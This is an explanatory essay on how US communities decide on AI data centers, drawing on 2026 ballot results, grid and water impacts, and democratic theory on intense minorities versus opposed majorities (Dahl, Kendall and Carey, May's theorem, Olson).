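# Intense minorities and opposed majorities in decisions about AI data centers

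## What is being decided, and by whom

A hyperscale data center is a very large computing facility that runs or trains artificial intelligence (AI) models, among other things, and often draws 50 megawatts of electricity or more. Technology companies want to build many more of them in the United States. Most Americans tell pollsters they do not want one nearby, while a smaller group uses AI tools every day and pays for them. Each new site therefore raises the old question of how a community should weigh the number of people who want something against how much they want it.

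The question comes up more often now partly because development is shifting from urban to rural areas. Wiseman (2026), of Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 87% of existing American data centers are in urban areas and 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. Local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth an estimated $156 billion in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

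### What the facility does, and why AI use leads to more of them

A data center is a warehouse of computer servers plus the machinery that powers and cools them. About half of the electricity runs the computing equipment and roughly another 40% runs the cooling, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report from the research service of the US Congress. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, one of the largest, will cover about 3,650 acres, similar to a big city's airport, and have up to 5,000 megawatts of computing power. Even 100 megawatts, which is modest by current standards, equals the consumption of 90,000 homes, according to *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026). Wiseman's rule of thumb would give 40,000 to 60,000 homes, so these comparisons give only a rough sense of scale.

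The servers do two kinds of AI work: training, which produces a model from a large body of data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer users' requests. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, explain that inference requests arrive in waves, so operators install enough servers for the busiest moments, and much of that hardware is underused the rest of the time. More use at the busiest hour therefore means more servers, even if average use is low. The study assumes that inference servers will run at only 20% of their computing capacity on average in 2030, against 80% for training servers, and that an idle AI server still draws a fifth of its maximum power. Inference is also a growing share of the work, as training is projected to fall from about 35% of AI server power in 2024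 to about 20% in 2030.

Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8% in 2030 (range 9.5% to 15.3%). Each generation of chips does more computation per unit of energy, but demand for computation is growing faster than efficiency. The exact figures are uncertain. Almost nobody has published measurements of utilization, so those numbers come from conversations with industry experts. Lawson and colleagues also cite a bank's forecast that only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two will open on time.

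### Where the effects fall

Some effects stay close to the site. Noise near the servers reaches about 90 decibels, loud enough to harm hearing. It is quieter past the property line, but neighbors still complain of a constant hum. Wiseman finds few if any peer-reviewed studies of this noise. Backup diesel generators emit nitrogen dioxide and soot. Operators expect to run them rarely, but Loudoun County, Virginia, has more than 4,000 of them. Wiseman also cites a study that found air downwind of a data center was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average, with measurable warming up to 500 meters away.

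The effects on water are also local. Tran (2026) points out in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* that the sector uses far less water than agriculture, and that the problem is new demand where supplies are already short. Residents near a Meta data center in Newton County, Georgia, reported wells running dry or becoming contaminated shortly after construction began. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish the cause. The host community also gets most of the local gains, which are some jobs, mainly during construction, and tax revenue, unless officials have waived it through abatements.

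Power costs spread much further. A utility that builds lines and plants for a data center recovers the money through its rates, and regulators decide how to split the cost between the data center and other customers. Other customers' bills can rise or fall, because a large new customer also spreads the utility's fixed costs over more sales. Lawson and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2025, electricity prices generally fell in the states where data center demand grew most.

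The effects appear worse where spare capacity has run out. PJM Interconnection operates the grid for more than 65 million people across 13 states and the District of Columbia, and its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of one year's price increases to data center demand. Tran divides that sum among the region's households and gets $300 to $400 each per year. This probably overstates the increase in household bills, because businesses pay part of the total, and some analysts partly blame PJM's own forecasting. National projections also vary widely. One model that Lawson and colleagues cite projects that average generation costs will rise 8% by 2030, while another projects that electricity costs will rise 6% to 29%. Regions without spare capacity also risk shortages on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights, although data centers do not appear to have caused a blackout so far.

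The benefits of the computing reach furthest. A person in Oregon can get an answer from a server in Virginia, and operators can move some tasks between regions. If one township rejects a project, no user loses service that day, but there is slightly less capacity for everyone at peak hours, and it may cost slightly more. So no single electorate matches the group of people affected. A township board answers to the people who would hear the cooling fans, but most customers of the regional grid and nearly all users live outside the township.

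### Who can say yes or no

No single American body decides whether a data center goes ahead. A project usually needs several approvals, from some or all of the following.

- Planning boards and planning commissions study applications and often only advise. The commission in Stafford County, Virginia, voted 4–3 to recommend denying 11 applications at once, according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford Planning Commission recommends denial of 11 data center applications* (2026).
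- City councils, township boards and county commissions usually cast the binding vote, often on a rezoning, which is a change in the uses a local government permits on a piece of land. Commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, voted 5–2 against one for a hyperscale data center, as Diaz (2026), in *Forsyth Commission votes down Rural Hall data center proposal*, reports. In Box Elder County, Utah, commissioners unanimously advanced a 40,000-acre project despite protests.
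- Voters decide for themselves when a measure reaches the ballot. On November 3, 2026 they favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, by the count of Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 restrictive measures, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that favored development. Nine of those 40 were non-binding.
- State permitting agencies rule on air emissions, water pollution and wetlands. New York paused its state environmental permits for new hyperscale sites in July 2026.
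- Utility regulators, usually a state public service commission, approve electricity rates and special power contracts.
- Courts hear complaints from developers and residents alike that a local government broke the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Pennsylvania judge ordered Upper Merion Township to halt its data center proceedings until a hearing the following week, soon after the developer sued.

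States can change who makes these decisions. West Virginia, for example, forbids its counties and municipalities from limiting data centers "in any way". The federal government has a narrower role, mostly in pollution rules, protected species and connections to the interstate grid.

When one of these bodies rejects a project, a data center may still be allowed on the site. *Palm Beach County commissioners reject Project Tango* (Hoffman, 2026) describes a 5–1 vote in Florida against a project whose site keeps an earlier approval for more than two million square feet of data center and warehouse space.

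Saline Township, Michigan, a farming community of 2,277 people, went through nearly the whole sequence. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning land for a 1.4-gigawatt data center. The Saline Post's *Related Digital, Landowners Sue Saline Township for Rezoning Denial* describes the crowd that packed the hall as overwhelmingly opposed. The developer and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. By October the township had settled, and a consent judgment (a settlement that a court enters as its order) let the project proceed in return for $14 million in local payments and some protections (Planet Detroit, 2025). Some residents then wanted a referendum and were frustrated when a board vote on the zoning map blocked one (ClickOnDetroit, 2026). The developer replied that the board had only updated the map to match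 the judgment.

Meanwhile, the power contracts went to the Michigan Public Service Commission, which received over 5,000 online comments and held a virtual hearing attended by more than 800 people (Mathews, *MPSC Approves DTE's Application To Service Saline Data Center*, 2025). The commission approved the contracts, and the state's attorney general appealed. She argues that the commission denied her office a contested hearing and left key terms of the contracts secret (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval*, 2026).

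Sources disagree about how much local approval matters compared with the other hurdles. Clark and Halsey argued in February 2026 that local opposition is a minor concern for the biggest operators, who prefer to expand existing campuses and mostly struggle to connect to the grid. For *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, Levy (2026) interviewed a developer who had the opposite worry, that a site with power could still be worthless without zoning. They could both be right, since a company looking for new land needs local approval, while a company adding a building to its own campus may not. But Clark and Halsey were writing before the November ballots, and five complete bans in one day make their view harder to defend for new sites.

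### How each side makes itself heard

Users mostly express their demand for AI by paying for a subscription, either themselves or through an employer. The revenue gives the AI company a reason to order more computing capacity, and eventually a developer applies to rezone land in some township. That application reflects a company's interest in profit as well as users' demand, and the users probably don't know the township exists.

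Residents vote, write to officials and turn up at meetings. When a data center came before the town of Matthews, North Carolina, the mayor told Levy that messages ran "999 to one against", even though the project would have funded half the town's budget. The mayor also said that anyone who voted for it would have lost their seat. Tran notes that this happened in Warrenton, Virginia, where residents voted out the entire town council in 2024 after it approved an Amazon data center.

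This division has exceptions. Many residents use AI, and Clark and Halsey found that users view a local site more favorably than non-users do. Technology money also reaches politics directly, through lobbying and campaign spending. Still, a local official typically has to weigh a company's offer to invest against a room full of constituents, with no common unit for comparing them.

### Direction, intensity and money

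A person's preference has a direction, which is whether they are for or against a proposal, and an intensity, which is how much they care about the outcome. An ordinary ballot records only direction, so a resident who would move away if the data center came counts as much as one who mildly dislikes the look of it. Sitting through a long hearing and paying for a subscription are both some evidence of intensity, but attending a hearing also depends on having a free evening, and paying for a subscription depends on having money.

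Economists usually express intensity in money, either as willingness to pay, the most a person would give to obtain an outcome, or as willingness to accept, the least a person would take to put up with one. The two can differ greatly for the same person. A retired farmer with $500 to spare could pay at most $500 to keep a data center away but might turn down $50,000 to live next to it. The appropriate measure depends on who holds the right to begin with, so choosing one means taking a position on whose land use comes first. If the developer is entitled to build, the neighbors would have to buy it off, and their willingness to pay is the relevant figure. Their willingness to accept is relevant if they are entitled to refuse, because the developer would then have to buy their consent.

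Users' stake in a particular data center is also easy to overestimate. Someone who pays $20 a month for an AI service values it at at least that much, possibly far more, and someone on a free plan may value it highly while paying nothing. But that is the value of the whole service. With more than 1,500 new data centers in development nationwide, losing any one of them would reduce the service's value to a typical user by only a small fraction.

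### An invented town

Suppose all 1,000 adults in a town vote on a proposed data center. It would cost 700 of them $100 each, counting noise, bills and everything else, and benefit the other 300 by $400 each. The town rejects it, 700 to 300, although the gains would have been 300 × $400 = $120,000 and the losses 700 × $100 = $70,000. Total welfare, meaning everyone's gains minus everyone's losses on a common scale, is $50,000 lower than if the town had approved it.

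This result depends on the minority caring a great deal more per head. If each supporter gains *g* and each opponent loses *l*, the minority has the larger total only when

300 × *g* > 700 × *l*, that is, when *g* / *l* > 700 / 300 ≈ 2.3.

The ratio in the town described is 4, well above the threshold. The threshold rises with the size of the majority. A 60–40 split requires a ratio above 1.5, and a 90–10 split requires one above 9.

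Now raise each opponent's loss to $200 and leave everything else alone. The ratio drops to 2 and the answer flips.

| | Opponents lose $100 each | Opponents lose $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 700 to 300 against | 700 to 300 against |
| Total gains | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total losses | $70,000 | $140,000 |
| Effect of building on total welfare | +$50,000 | −$20,000 |

The tipping point is a loss of about $171 per opponent. An official would not be able to tell from the vote count whether the town is above or below it.

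The example simplifies by treating a dollar as worth the same to everyone and by placing all the beneficiaries inside the town, where they can vote. Most real users live elsewhere. Whether real disputes resemble either column needs to be tested. The November ballots show which way each electorate leaned, but not the ratio of *g* to *l*, so they don't answer that question.

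## Dahl's intensity problem

In the November ballots, every vote counted the same, however much the voter cared. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, devoted chapter 4 of *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) to this problem. In much of the book he argues with James Madison, who wanted the American Constitution to stop majorities from violating the rights of minorities. Dahl saw intensity of preference as a modern, psychological version of those rights. He suggested that a modern Madison might want a government that stops a nearly indifferent majority from forcing its policy on a minority that cares a great deal.

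Dahl valued political equality, but he doubted that anyone would want majority rule in every case. *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) quotes his reason: someone who accepts the rule when both sides care roughly equally "might find it intolerable" when a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. The intensity problem is whether, and how, that minority should prevail.

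### Four towns with the same vote

Dahl classified disagreements by how citizens are distributed along a line from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. The table below applies the idea to four invented towns of 1,000 voters, each of which rejects a data center by 550 to 450. To connect the distributions to total welfare, the last column values a strong preference at $400 and a mild one at $100, a step Dahl would have distrusted.

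| Town | Strongly for | Mildly for | Mildly against | Strongly against | Effect of building on total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people near the middle | 50 | 400 | 500 | 50 | −$10,000 |
| Mild majority, intense minority | 400 | 50 | 500 | 50 | +$95,000 |
| Two intense camps | 400 | 50 | 50 | 500 | −$40,000 |
| Intense majority, mild minority | 50 | 400 | 50 | 500 | −$145,000 |

Majority rule works well when most people hold views near the middle. Few of the losers mind much, and politicians can win votes by proposing something moderate. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, Dahl thought such single-peaked preferences were compatible with democracy because most citizens can accept the result.

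Majority rule looks doubtful when a mild majority faces an intense minority, as in the only town in the table where the vote and the total give different results. The 500 mild opponents get something they hardly care about, while 400 people who care a lot lose out. Equal votes were supposed to treat everyone's interests equally, and it isn't obvious that they do here.

Two intense camps create a different problem. The vote picks the option with the higher total welfare, but the 400 people who lose care greatly about the outcome and are nearly as numerous as the winners. Few people support a compromise because hardly anyone has a moderate view. If the losers refuse to obey, the winners can't easily make them. Dahl thought democracy could not cope with this distribution, and the American Civil War is the standard example.

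In the last town, the larger group also cares more, so majority rule and intensity of preference favor the same decision.

### Seeing how much other people care

An official can use this only if she knows which town she is in. Dahl worried that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, let alone compare the strength of two people's feelings. He instead treated what people say and do as a rough guide to what they feel. People do the same when they judge that one friend is more upset than another.

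In *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's "Preface"* (1957), the philosopher Douglas Morgan called Dahl's perplexity about the basis of judgments about intensity "peculiar". In a note on a related point, he remarked that when his head aches, no amount of contrary evidence will convince him that it doesn't. That seems right, but it doesn't help the official much, because Dahl's difficulty is about comparing the feelings of different people. A resident may be quite certain how much the hum of a cooling fan would bother him, and his neighbor may be equally certain how much she wants the tax revenue, but the official still can't tell from this which feeling is stronger.

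Dahl's substitute, judging intensity by what people say and do, has weaknesses too. People can easily exaggerate how strongly they feel, and they have a reason to if they know that strong feelings carry extra weight. Actions are better evidence because they require some sacrifice, but the same action requires more of some people than of others. People also act from motives other than preference. Kendall and Carey describe a man who wants most of all to take his paycheck and disappear, but who goes home to his family because he thinks it his duty. His behavior would suggest the opposite of what he wants. Similarly, some people at a zoning hearing may be there because they think citizens ought to attend.

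Still, rough evidence can be enough when the difference in intensity is large. In the town with the mild majority, an official needs to know only whether the ratio of supporters' concern to opponents' is clearly above the tipping point, not whether it is exactly four to one. She can sometimes learn this from Dahl's method if she has some idea who is missing from the hearing.

### What courts and the Senate protect

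Dahl concluded that neither the courts nor the Senate solves the intensity problem. Madison's admirers pointed to both as constitutional protections for minorities, because courts can strike down laws and every state gets two senators. Each institution does protect some minorities, but nothing in its design ensures that those minorities are the intense ones.

Under judicial review, the power of courts to overturn what elected bodies decide, a minority wins or loses on the strength of its legal claim, regardless of how strongly it feels. The Saline Township dispute is a local example, although it ended in a settlement rather than a ruling. The strength of the developer's claim of unlawful exclusion did not depend on how much the company wanted the project, and residents would not have had a stronger case in court because they dreaded it.

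The Senate gives some groups extra weight because of where they live. California has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators, so a group concentrated in small states gets far more weight than its numbers would give it. If 30% of the voters in every state care passionately about something, they get no extra weight, because they are still a 30% minority in every state. Wyoming's ranchers may feel strongly about grazing rules, but the Senate would overrepresent them even if they didn't.

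Most constitutional checks make it harder to pass something new, so they help minorities who like things as they are. An intense minority that wants a data center built needs a decision in its favor, which an extra veto doesn't provide. Adding checks to the approval process would mostly help opponents, whether or not they felt strongly.

According to Wikisum, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the intensity problem. That goes further than his evidence. He showed that two prominent American institutions pick out minorities by something other than intensity, which doesn't rule out a procedure that picks them out by intensity. Later theorists proposed such procedures, including quadratic voting, in which each further vote on an issue costs the voter more than the last. These may or may not work, but Dahl couldn't rule them out by examining the Senate. His conclusion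 holds for the remedies he examined, but extending it to every possible rule would require an argument that nobody can ever measure intensity well enough. His own reliance on behavior as a substitute for measuring it directly suggests that he didn't believe that.

### What Dahl relied on instead

Dahl thought democracies protect minorities mainly through habits and shared values. In his view, most Americans agreed on enough basic norms to rule out intolerable options before anyone voted. He also thought the Constitution had lasted because American society was democratic, and that people who credited the Constitution with keeping it democratic had the causation backwards.

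Organized groups bargain within those shared limits. Krouse (1982) explains in *Polyarchy & Participation* that Dahl called this "minorities rule": leaders who face regular elections must pay attention to many different minorities, while most people stay out of most disputes. An active group therefore has a good chance of being heard at some stage. People who care more are more likely to organize, so intensity has some influence even without a formal rule.

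In *Frustrated Majorities* (Hill, 2022), Seth Hill gives a more specific account of how that might happen. He argues that politicians often side with intense minorities, on issues such as gun control and abortion, because doing so improves their chances of election. In the invented town described earlier, 700 people oppose a data center and 300 support it. Suppose that 5% of the opponents and 40% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue. A commissioner who backs the majority then pleases 35 of these voters and angers 120. She has a better chance of election if she approves the project, although most of her constituents oppose it.

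The mechanism depends on the intense minority having votes where the decision is made, and most heavy AI users live elsewhere. Opponents vote where the facility would go, and in Warrenton they ousted the council. So the informal route that Dahl trusted works much better for a data center's opponents than for heavy AI users. Companies can partly make up for this by lobbying and offering local payments, but their spending reflects expected profit, which is a poor measure of how much their users care.

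Bargaining also requires room for compromise. Data centers offer more of it than slavery did, because a developer can make a building smaller or quieter, move it back from the road, or pay the town more. But five electorates voted for complete bans in November, which suggests that in some places no compromise would be acceptable to both sides.

### Kendall and Carey's reply

Willmoore Kendall and George Carey, two conservative political theorists, answered Dahl twelve years later in the *American Political Science Review*. They begin with two couples who are having coffee after dinner and must choose between bridge, a film, chamber music on the radio, and conversation. Three of them have only mild preferences. The fourth, Mr. Smith, has a very strong preference for conversation, because he is too tired for cards or a film and has listened to chamber music all afternoon.

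Kendall and Carey separate two questions about this evening: which choice is correct, and which will best preserve good relations in the group. They note that some theorists think both have the same easy answer, which is to let Mr. Smith have his way. When the other three all want bridge, though, this maximizes total welfare only if he cares more than three times as much as each of them does. Kendall and Carey explicitly reject the idea that an intense preference should win just because it is intense.

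Separating those two questions leads to Kendall and Carey's main complaint, that Dahl gives no ethical justification for departing from majority rule. He starts by suggesting that majority rule may be intolerable in some cases, which sounds like a moral judgment, but his explanation is about stability. Morgan had made a similar complaint in 1957, when he wrote that Dahl's refusal to wrestle with ethical issues left the central questions unexplored. Krouse later argued that Dahl did have values and was relying on them without saying so. Dahl claimed not to be judging whether the American system was desirable, but then praised its contribution to social peace as "no negligible contribution".

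This complaint holds, and it matters in practice because fairness and stability can favor different people. Stability is a reason to give way to those who can cause trouble. Elderly residents might suffer more than anyone from a data center's noise but be too frail to organize, sue or even move, so concern for stability gives an official no reason to listen to them. It does give the official reason to listen carefully to a developer with lawyers on retainer, who can disrupt a township for years. If intense minorities have a moral claim, it must rest on something else, such as the size of their loss or a right that the majority would violate.

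Their own position is closer to Dahl's than the criticism implies. Nugent, in *Willmoore Kendall and the Deliberate Sense of the Community*, explains that they wanted majorities to make decisions that nearly everybody would go along with, because a system that keeps provoking its losers may break down. That is also an argument from stability, but they make it openly. They argue that a theory built only on popular sovereignty and equal votes gives no grounds for siding with a minority for the sake of justice or stability, and that anyone who wants those goods should include them in the theory from the beginning.

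### How intensities become known

Surveys often ask whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly", and researchers treat the answers as a measure of intensity. Kendall and Carey also thought it highly doubtful that these answers capture anything useful to a political system that has to handle intense disagreement. They have a point. Two people may both tell a pollster that they strongly oppose a data center when only one of them will spend two years fighting it. An official deciding what the losers will put up with needs to be able to tell these two people apart.

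Despite this criticism, a survey answer of "strongly oppose" is evidence, though weak, of how much someone would lose. An official who cares about harm as well as political trouble wants to know how many people expect to suffer, including those who will never act. Surveys also reach people who stay away from hearings.

Their alternative was for participants to learn about one another by dealing with one another. Nugent quotes their question as whether a community's preferences should be "merely counted, or both counted and weighed". In their account, each participant does the weighing without a formula, using personal knowledge of the others to anticipate how they will react, as when Mr. Smith's friends can see that he is tired. A small community can manage this with few formal institutions, but a large and varied one needs elaborate ones. They thought the American Constitution supplied these,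 with representatives who meet constantly, bargain, and find it hard to act on a slim majority. In their view, supporters and opponents of a change must also persuade a "jury" of citizens whom the issue doesn't affect.

This is a plausible description of how a good legislature works, but their treatment of the Civil War shows a problem with it. Dahl saw the war as what happens when two intense camps collide. Kendall and Carey reply that the most a political system can do is help each side anticipate the other correctly. They give the American system an A+ for this, citing an 1850 Senate speech in which John C. Calhoun warned that the agitation over slavery would end in disunion. But the country still went to war, so knowing how strongly the other side feels is not enough to solve the problem. Their account also leaves out enslaved people, who felt more strongly about slavery than anyone and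 had no representatives to convey those feelings.

A township has a similar gap. Board members know their neighbors and can tell a grumbler from someone who is frightened for her well, but they don't know the distant users and can't judge how strongly they feel. A township also has few disinterested people to act as a jury, since nearly everyone in it will either hear the fans or share the tax revenue. Kendall and Carey's reasoning therefore favors a body large enough to include both groups, such as a state legislature. It also counts against a referendum, because they thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary voters to work out how the losers would react.

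### Which distribution each side needs

The argument from intensity for building a data center over local objections requires a mildly opposed majority and an intense minority in favor. The supporters counted in the decision must care about the particular site, not just about AI, and must care enough more than the opponents to outweigh their smaller numbers. Heavy AI users are poor candidates, since losing one site among more than 1,500 would affect each of them very little. Landowners fit better. Suppose one farmer would gain $10 million by selling to a developer, and 1,000 residents would lose $5,000 each. Building would produce a net gain of $5 million, but only because of the farmer's profit. Many people would hesitate to call that a good reason to overrule everyone else, which supports Kendall and Carey's view that intensity alone doesn't entitle a group to win.

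Opponents have an easier task. If they rely on majority rule, they only need the votes. If they also want to claim that they care more, they need the town with the intense majority, where nobody has an intensity argument against them. The mayor of Matthews described something close to this when he reported messages running 999 to one, though people who write to a mayor are not a random sample. If both sides felt strongly, opponents would still win the vote, and probably the comparison of total intensity, but they would owe a large and unhappy minority an explanation and perhaps a compromise.

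All of this assumes that the town is the right group to count. Suppose the decision belongs to a region where a million users would each gain $1 from the new site and 1,000 neighbors would each lose $2,000. The supporters are now the mild majority and the neighbors are the intense minority. The neighbors would lose $2 million in total and the users would gain $1 million, so the argument from intensity protects the neighbors. If each user gained $3, total gains would exceed total losses and the argument would no longer protect them. An advocate for the site may be right that the town is too small to represent everyone affected, but in the larger electorate he can no longer present his side as the intense minority.

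## The case for letting the local majority decide

When a town settles a data center dispute by ballot, each resident gets one vote, however much they care about the outcome. Dahl thought this was sometimes a weakness, but defenders of majority rule usually see it as a strength, partly because it treats residents as equals and partly because people with intense interests already have other ways to influence officials.

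### Equal votes and equal standing

Residents will still disagree about a data center after all the hearings, and somebody has to decide. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority decision respects people because it gives each person's view the most weight it can have when everyone's view counts equally.

Weighing intensity would give some residents more say than others. Suppose a man and a woman live equally close to a proposed data center. He grew up beside a highway and puts up with noise, while she finds a constant hum unbearable. She would lose more if it were built, which is a good reason to protect her from the noise. But he could reasonably object if his tolerance for noise gave him less say in how the town is run.

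This argument is about who has the authority to decide, so it doesn't show that majorities decide well. Voters can take their neighbors' losses into account, but nothing forces them to. Giving each resident an equal vote gives residents equal standing with one another, but it leaves out users who live elsewhere.

Equal votes also avoid the problem that people can fake or exaggerate how strongly they feel. Suppose the town asks everyone to rate their concern from 1 to 10 and adds up the ratings on each side. A supporter whose honest answer is 4 has a reason to write 10. If everyone does this, the totals give the same result as a majority vote. If only some people do, those who exaggerate gain influence. In a majority vote between two options, people have no reason to misreport their preference, because voting against their own side cannot help it. This objection is weaker against a system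 that charges people for extra votes, since they must then give something up to claim a stronger preference.

### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May gave majority rule a more formal defense in a 1952 paper in *Econometrica*. In his setup, a group chooses between two options, such as building and not building. Each voter submits +1 for building, −1 for not building, or 0 for indifference, and a rule turns these ballots into a group decision of +1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

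- Decisiveness: the rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of ballots.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which ballot, so two voters could swap ballots without changing the result.
- Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike. If every voter reverses their ballot, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or a win for building, and one voter moves toward building, then building wins.

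The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of ballots of each kind matters. Suppose 500 residents vote for a data center and 500 vote against. If everyone reverses their ballot, the numbers are still 500 and 500, so the result has to stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, and only a tie meets both requirements. If one opponent then switches sides, making it 501 to 499, building wins by positive responsiveness, and it keeps winning if more opponents switch. By neutrality, a majority against building also wins.

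Other rules fail at least one condition. Requiring two-thirds support for approval breaks neutrality, because it favors leaving the land as it is. Giving the mayor two votes breaks anonymity.

May's decisiveness condition, not anonymity, rules out intensity. It requires a single result for each set of ballots, and his ballots contain only +1, −1 and 0. A town where 700 opponents would lose $100 each and one where they would lose $10,000 each can produce identical ballots, so a decisive rule has to treat them identically. Suppose instead that residents write down how many dollars they would gain or lose, and the town honestly adds up the amounts. This rule fails decisiveness, but it is neutral and responsive, and it is anonymous because swapping two people's forms leaves the total unchanged. Anonymity does prevent officials from giving extra votes to people who they believe care more, such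 as everyone within half a mile.

May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only rule that meets his conditions when ballots record which option each voter prefers but not how strongly. Someone who wants ballots to record intensity can accept the proof and still disagree, so the case against recording it has to rest on voters' equal standing or on the risk that people will pretend to care more than they do. The theorem also covers only two options, while a real project could be smaller, quieter or somewhere else, so whoever writes the ballot question has a lot of influence.

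### Why companies organize before residents do

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes tend to organize better than large groups with small ones. Suppose a developer would gain $2 million from a project, while 10,000 households would lose $300 each, or $3 million altogether, and every $1,000 either side spends on lobbying raises its chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. The developer spends the money because that improvement is worth $2,000 to it. The improvement is worth $3,000 to the households together, but only 30 cents to any one of them. Each household does better by leaving the work to others, so the larger interest may go unrepresented.

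The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or many.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually get their way quietly |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse the public against an organized opponent | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organize |

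A data center that raises everyone's electricity bill slightly looks like client politics. The developer follows every utility commission meeting, while most customers don't know the meetings happen.

Companies also get to officials early. *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (Mathur and Sharma, 2026) reports that Susan Bourgeois heard her first data center pitch in a hotel lobby, 15 minutes after she was appointed to lead Louisiana's economic development agency. In Hermantown, Minnesota, a small city next to Duluth, local news reports in 2025 revealed that officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and had known about a large data center proposal for about a year before the public did. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, such as keeping land prices down, but secrecy in Hermantown also let the project's backers make their case to officials before potential opponents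 knew about the proposal.

On this view, the ballot offsets the company's ability to hire lobbyists and lawyers, because the company can't vote. Voting also takes much less effort than lobbying, especially when people are already at the polls to choose a senator, so a vote can draw in residents who would never have organized.

This argument is weaker when applied to the nearest neighbors, who are also a small group with large stakes. Noise concentrates costs on them, which makes the conflict interest-group politics in Wilson's typology. Once they hear about a project, they often organize better than the developer does, as the mayor of Matthews found. The argument is therefore strongest while a project is still confidential, and for costs spread over many people, such as electricity bills. Earlier disclosure would address the secrecy more directly than a referendum, although officials have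 more reason to disclose if they know that voters can overrule them.

Getting on the ballot also takes organization, and by Olson's reasoning, this should be harder in a state than in a town. The group Conserve Ohio wanted a statewide ban on large data centers on the November ballot but had collected only 76,626 of the about 413,000 signatures it needed, according to *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). It now hopes to get the ban on the 2027 ballot, but Ohio bases the signature requirement on the number of votes cast for governor, and Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reports that record turnout has made the group's task harder. In Clarksville, Arkansas, petitions with 425 signatures each were enough to force votes on two bond ordinances for a data center, one of them for up to $50 billion.

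### How towns voted in 2026

In April, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted roughly 2 to 1 to restrict future data center projects by requiring voter approval for tax incentives. The city already had a data center project that President Trump supported. In *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, Katzenberger (2026) calls the referendum the first of its kind.

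Monterey Park, California, went further in June and banned data centers permanently. The campaign began with a proposal to replace an office building with a data center of about 250,000 square feet, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC* (2026). The Real Deal's *Data center developers ousted from Monterey Park as voters approve permanent ban* (2026) reports that more than 86% of voters supported the ban in an early count. Only another citywide vote, not the city council, can repeal it.

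Six local measures came to a vote before November, and the side that wanted limits won all six. Voters in 10 states then decided 41 measures on November 3, and 40 went against data centers. The table uses Bonatesta's breakdown of those 40.

| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Partial ban, for example on large facilities only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
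| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Zoning for areas that had none | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Passed |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
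| Permission to use particular land | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4); Boulder City, Nevada | Failed |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Failed |

Whether a ban is complete or partial is a matter of judgment. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Bonatesta counts three.

These measures also give voters different roles. In Wilmington, residents voted on particular pieces of land. Grove City's measure requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. If such a project also needs the city council's approval, its supporters must win both decisions, while its opponents can block it by winning either one. Each vote may satisfy May's conditions, but the process as a whole is no longer neutral. In some states, it is also legally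 uncertain whether voters may decide a rezoning.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, spread over 18 communities, and most of the results were lopsided. The VW independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026) reports that roughly 80% of Wilmington's voters rejected all four rezonings, which the city's leaders had proposed. Nearly 77% in Upper Sandusky approved a ban, and more than 87% in Perry supported the financial guarantees. *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* (Knobel, 2026) reports that the limit passed 80–20. The vote stopped the city from annexing 600 acres for an Amazon project and left it unclear what would happen to another site already under construction, according to *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026). Piqua's voters banned data centers by about 2 to 1 and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor,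 who had approved a Meta data center a year earlier.

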